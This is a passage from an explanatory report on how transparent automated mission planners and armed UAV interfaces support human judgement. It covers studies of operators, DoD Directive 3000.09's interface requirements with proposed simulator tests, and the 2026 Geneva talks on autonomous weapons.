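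Some experiments have even found that workload fell with a more transparent display. The students who used the Australian Recommender often reported less workload with the fuller display, and *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* also reports a reduction. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the lighter load to their use of symbols and graphics instead of text. The Army's panel was also largely a graph, so format alone cannot explain the difference. Unlike the Army's graph, which replaced nothing that the aviators needed to do, the Recommender's graphics replaced arithmetic that the students would otherwise have done in their heads.

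Transparency's average effect on performance is less certain than the narrative reviews imply. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Sargent and colleagues that found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. But in *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (University of Toronto, 2023), Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

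These findings can both be correct. "Transparency" can mean a confidence rating, a sentence of reasoning, raw sensor data or a lesson about the algorithm, and a pool of studies may contain more of one than another. Finding no average benefit across ten varied studies also doesn't show that there is none. Knowing which information helped with which task is more useful to a designer than knowing the average effect.

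*Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis by Johnson, pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 on adaptive automation, which, like the Army's software, changes how much it does. In industrial and similar settings, such automation reliably reduced workload. Trust developed better when the software responded to events or the operator's state and made its changes transparent. This gives some support to showing people when and why a task passes between them and the software, although most comparisons of adaptive with ordinary automation don't show how much a display should explain.

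### Explaining before take-off and after landing

Nearly all these studies assume that people receive the explanation while they work. Christopher Miller, an American researcher on human-automation interaction, has proposed giving much of it before and after the mission, when people have attention to spare.

One of Miller's reasons is that experienced human crews in dangerous work often talk less during a task than poorly integrated ones. They have trained together, planned the task together and discussed earlier tasks afterwards, so each member already knows how the others think and needs only a few words. Miller treats training, planning and debriefing as forms of transparency that take place before or after the task.

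Speed is another reason. Software can assess a complicated situation and choose an action faster than a person can read an account of it. If the commander has to follow every step before the software acts, the help comes too late, and the commander has used the attention that the software was supposed to free up.

On a helicopter mission, the proposal might work as follows. Before take-off, the planner shows the commander how it would respond to a missile launcher beside the route. It assumes a range of five kilometres for this type of missile, chooses the detour closest to the old route, and waits 30 seconds before proposing a UAV to scout the detour. When a launcher appears in flight, a circle on the map and the words "detour, scouting to follow" remind the commander of these steps. After landing, the crew replays the moment when the planner assigned a UAV to a leg that the commander had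 deliberately left unscouted. The commander learns that the planner cannot recognise a deliberate omission, and can tell it about such legs next time.

A briefing like this could have warned the German aviators that their planner might make soldiers walk to their target, and they would then have recognised this behaviour when they saw the strange plan.

Pharmer and colleagues provide a partial test. Students in a simulated ship used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions. They had learned that a ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other one, but the aid sometimes advised a left turn because it was safer. An earlier version of the aid ignored this rule. The new version took it into account, and the instructions before the task told students this. Students followed correct advice to turn left 61 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent in the earlier study, and followed wrong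 advice 68 per cent of the time, down from 85 per cent.

This pattern is consistent with calibrated reliance, but each comparison is between different groups of students, and both the aid and the instructions had changed. The students may have accepted more left turns because the new advice was easier to reconcile with the rule, regardless of what they had read beforehand.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed half of another 56 students the aid's confidence in each recommendation while they worked. This made no significant difference to how often they followed either good or bad advice. It was a weak test of explaining during the task, because similar confidence figures could mean very different accuracy. When the aid displayed a confidence of 65 to 69 per cent, its advice was right only 59 per cent of the time, and when it displayed 75 to 80 per cent, it was always right. Students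 had little reason to treat a 68 on one trial differently from a 76 on the next.

The two kinds of explanation may depend on each other. In one of the Australian experiments, students benefited from a transparent display only after practice. Crews might likewise need to learn what a symbol means before the mission so that they can read it at a glance during the flight. But crews can forget what they learned, and a software update can make it wrong. A commander who learned last month that the planner stays six kilometres from a launcher may not notice that it now stays five kilometres away.

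Preparation also cannot give crews information that only becomes available during the flight. No briefing could have told the students who directed a UAV over an enemy-held island when its vehicle recognition would fail. Unforeseen threats are even harder to prepare for. If the UAV detects an unknown type of launcher, the planner may substitute the range of the most similar type in its database, and a commander who has rehearsed with familiar missiles will assume that the circle on the map shows a known range. Because a debriefing could reveal the mistake only if the crew returned, the display would need to mark the range as a guess during the flight.

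## What rules on autonomous weapons ask of the operator's display

The UAVs in the Munich helicopter campaign carried sensors and no weapons. A commander who approved a bad plan could endanger the crew and its passengers, but no UAV could attack the wrong people. American tests of launched effects have already included armed UAVs. The US Department of Defense's rules for such weapons also cover the operator's display.

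### From scouting to weapons

At Fort Irwin in July 2026, two launched effects found and reported a threat and a third struck it. To use the two scouts well, a crew needs to know much the same things as a Munich commander: where each one is, what it has searched, and how certain its findings are. For the strike, somebody must also determine whether the object is a lawful target, who else is near it, and whether the likely harm to them is acceptable.

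Mistakes are also harder to correct in an attack than in reconnaissance. A commander can send the UAV back to check a doubtful scouting report, but an operator who doubts an attack has only the seconds before the weapon arrives to act. A wrong approval may harm civilians who never appeared on the display.

Friedrich and Schulte addressed situation awareness and moral judgement in armed teaming in work from 2023 and 2025. The two need separate tests, because an operator who scores well on awareness may remember that a bus is standing beside the missile launcher and still approve the attack. Judgement is also harder to score, because two well-informed officers may disagree about how much risk to the bus is acceptable. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by including cases with a clear answer, such as an attack that the mission's rules forbid. A concept for an armed cockpit can set out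 what the crew should know before an attack, but only results from such cases could show that this knowledge improves the crew's decisions.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The 2023 text is still on the department's website. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed an update.

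Those definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An armed UAV is semi-autonomous if a Black Hawk crew sends it to destroy one missile launcher they have picked out, and autonomous if they tell it to destroy any launcher of that type in a valley.

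In a semi-autonomous system, software may find possible targets, identify them, rank them and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage.

For both kinds of weapon, the directive sets three requirements for the interface so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

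Under the SAT model, these requirements cover little more than Level 1, state and intention. A display could meet their wording without giving the software's reasons for choosing a target, its predictions or its uncertainty. A separate clause calls for the weapon's technology and data to be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must also be able to audit and explain them. Scharre (2023), a specialist in military autonomy at the think tank CNAS, noted that this clause was new and linked it to deep learning, whose workings are often hard to explain. But the relevant personnel need not be the operator. An engineer who can reconstruct the software's choice a week later might satisfy the clause, but that would be too late to help anyone decide whether to approve the attack.

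The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* required "traceable" feedback on system status in its 2012 version, but the 2023 version changed this to "transparent" feedback. The directive defines neither word, but "traceable" suggests a record that investigators can follow afterwards, while "transparent" suggests feedback that an operator can understand at the time.

The rules do not cover unarmed platforms, so the Munich UAVs would be exempt. Read literally, the exclusion would also cover the two scouts at Fort Irwin, although an attack may depend on what they report. The department could avoid that gap by treating the scouts and the striker as one weapon system. Otherwise, a crew using a display that meets the requirements might approve a strike based on a target position from a display that is exempt from them.

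### A test for each requirement

The directive requires realistic testing but specifies no measure for judging whether an interface is good enough. The experiments on mission planners suggest a suitable measure in each case.

| What the directive requires | Measure | A possible test in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Operators readily understand the interface | Comprehension | Blank the screens and ask what the weapon will do next if the operator does nothing |
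| It gives transparent feedback on status | Comprehension after a change | Disable a sensor and ask what the weapon can still do |
| Operators can make informed and appropriate decisions | Detection of a wrong plan | Propose some wrong targets and count how many the operator rejects |
| Procedures for deactivation are clear | Time to stop an action | Make an attack wrong after approval and record whether the operator stops it in time |

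Asking operators what happens if they do nothing is useful because one weapon may wait for approval while another may attack unless somebody intervenes. An operator who confuses the two could cause an attack by hesitating. Operators' ratings of the display would not reveal this confusion.

A test of whether operators know the weapon's status has to include faults, because when everything works, an operator can answer correctly just by assuming that it does. Loss of data from the weapon needs a separate test, because a symbol that has stopped updating can look the same as one showing normal operation.

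Detecting wrong targets is the most demanding test to run. Suppose 20 operators each face one wrong target and all of them reject it. The result looks perfect, but it is compatible with a fairly high rate of error. If p is the true chance of missing a wrong target, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If operators miss about 14 per cent of wrong targets, they still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all 20 in a test. A test of 20 trials with no misses therefore cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that operators would miss one wrong target in eight. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300 trials without a miss.

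Ten pilots could produce 300 trials if each judged 30 wrong targets. If one proposal in ten is wrong, each pilot has to judge 300 proposals, which takes five hours at one a minute. Trials with the same pilot are not fully independent, so the test would need more than 300 of them. Making half of the proposals wrong would save time, but it would make the display look more effective than it is. In the Australian experiments, people using the more transparent display caught fewer bad plans when the software was usually right, as it should be in a weapon that an army is ready to field.

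The time needed to stop an attack has several parts. In a hypothetical case, an armed UAV begins its final approach three kilometres from a target at 50 metres a second, so it will arrive in 60 seconds. As the approach begins, a lorry full of people pulls up beside the target. The operator takes 20 seconds to notice the lorry, 10 to decide and 5 to work the controls, and the radio link adds 2. The order to stop arrives after 37 seconds, with 23 to spare. If the operator is studying pictures from another UAV and notices the lorry only after 45 seconds, the order arrives after 62 seconds, two seconds too late.

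"Clear procedures" mainly affect the five seconds at the controls. Cutting these to two would save the people in the second case by one second, but an alert that drew the operator's attention within ten seconds would save far more time. A test that tells operators to stop the weapon and times how long they take at the controls would therefore leave out the longest part of the task. A good test should count how many attacks operators stop in time, since a good average response time can hide a few very late responses. It should also include attacks that ought to go ahead, because otherwise an operator who stopped every attack would get full marks.

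### Who has to test it

The directive makes the Army and the other armed services, which design the interface, responsible for realistic testing of the weapon during development and in operational conditions, and for certifying that operators have had the necessary training. They must also test later changes, which matters for software that developers keep updating.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees standards and metrics for tests during development. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for realistic operational tests and evaluates whether the systems that office oversees have met them.

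Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials verify that the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. They do not have to verify the three interface requirements until the second approval, when the display has already been built. If they find then that operators misread it, fixing the problem could mean rebuilding the display and retraining the operators.

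Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. Neither do certain autonomous weapons that an operator supervises, such as those that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against incoming missiles. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers a system that finds a target, ranks it first and presents it to an operator for approval. Such a system must still meet the interface requirements and go through ordinary testing, but the officials do not separately verify that its operators can exercise judgement. The weapon stays exempt even if the operator approves whatever the software ranks first, as long as that approval counts as selecting the target.

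The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, quoted a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review under the 2012 version.

The organisation also objected that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgement is or who decides. This is a weakness for test designers, because it leaves open how many wrong targets an operator may miss. The directive does instruct officials to develop concrete, testable requirements, so individual programmes may have their own figures. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that, contrary to a common belief, the directive does not require a "human in the loop" and the phrase never appeared in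 the department's policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on possible elements of an agreement. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), resembled the American directive in several places. It called for understandable human-machine interfaces, training, and a way to deactivate a weapon in time or have it disable itself.

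Unlike the directive, which does not mention automation bias, the draft asked states to prevent or reduce this tendency to defer to machines as far as possible. A clear display could meet the American interface requirements even if operators approved everything on it, whereas the draft gave testers a reason to count how many wrong proposals operators accept. The draft also called for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. These limits reduce the harm from a mistake the operator misses.

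By the summer of 2026, the draft also contained provisions to make autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep them. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the report affirmed the need for human control and judgement but no longer mentioned any of the four qualities. It attributed the weaker text to certain states, including Russia and the United States, although American policy itself includes explainability.

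In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, says the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. An operator might meet that requirement through training, even if the display doesn't show why the system made a particular choice.

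The November review conference had to decide what to do with the report. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Negotiators compromised on 21 November. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 member countries will work on an instrument and experts will report back in 2028, but that the decision does not mention a legally binding one. The talks have therefore produced no new obligation for designers of cockpit displays.

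In a working paper for the September session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which had asked for binding rules within a year, recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The Pentagon's directive contains no such ban and relies more on testing, review and the judgement of commanders and operators. Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous attack on a person would be unacceptable however informative the operator's display was.

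### Whether an informed approval is control

Suppose software proposes a target, the display explains the choice, and an operator who understands the explanation approves it. On one view, the operator is in control because they know what the weapon will do and can prevent it. Some official positions come close to this view, though none reduces control to a veto. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the expert group that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand. At the preparatory meeting, according to its transcript, Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide on its form.

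The directive applies this view in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must let the operator intervene and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. There are good arguments for this arrangement. Few people would say that a pilot who chose a homing missile's target had no control over the attack, even though nobody steers the missile after launch. Constant control would also require a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. A crew under attack from several missiles may also be too slow to approve each defensive shot.

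Critics counter that an operator's approval can meet the formal requirement without being much of a decision. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that oversight of military AI nominally keeps a human in the loop, but that automation bias, the systems' opacity, and institutional and political pressure undermine it. They regard this as a failure of governance more than of technology. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), and wants it alongside the other limits in the draft.

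Time pressure could make an operator's approval meaningless. Suppose the software proposes a target every 40 seconds and the operator needs 60 seconds to check one against the original pictures. The operator can then check at most two in three. The rest have to wait, or the operator approves them unchecked. A display that summarises the evidence might cut the time to 30 seconds, so that the operator can give every target some attention. But if the operator reads only the summary and not the pictures, they are checking only whether the software's account is consistent.

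Deference is hard to see from outside, since the Munich commanders' high acceptance rates could reflect either habit or careful agreement. The Australian students still accepted roughly a quarter to a third of the bad plans. That share can't be applied directly to trained officers choosing targets, but it shows that people who have both a good explanation and the power to refuse don't always refuse when they should.

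The operator may also depend on the software for every fact. If the software mistakes a farm lorry for a missile launcher, the map label, the predicted damage and the stated reason for attacking may all repeat the mistake. The explanation is then coherent, so even an operator who fully understands it has no reason to object. A second UAV's picture or a report from nearby soldiers could reveal the error, but only if it reaches the operator without passing through the same classification software.

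The disagreement is partly about facts that experiments could establish. A useful experiment would show operators wrong targets with persuasive explanations, and vary how long they have to decide and whether they can consult an independent source. If operators rejected nearly all the wrong targets in the time a real attack allows, the case for counting their approval as control would be much stronger. If they did so only with the independent source, rules on displays would have to require that source as well as an understandable interface.

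A veto needs a stricter test than an approval because, as with the associate system's takeovers, an operator who does nothing lets the action go ahead. Researchers would have to check whether operators who let a wrong attack proceed had noticed it. Even excellent results would not answer the ICRC's objection to autonomous attacks on people. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, however much the technology improves.
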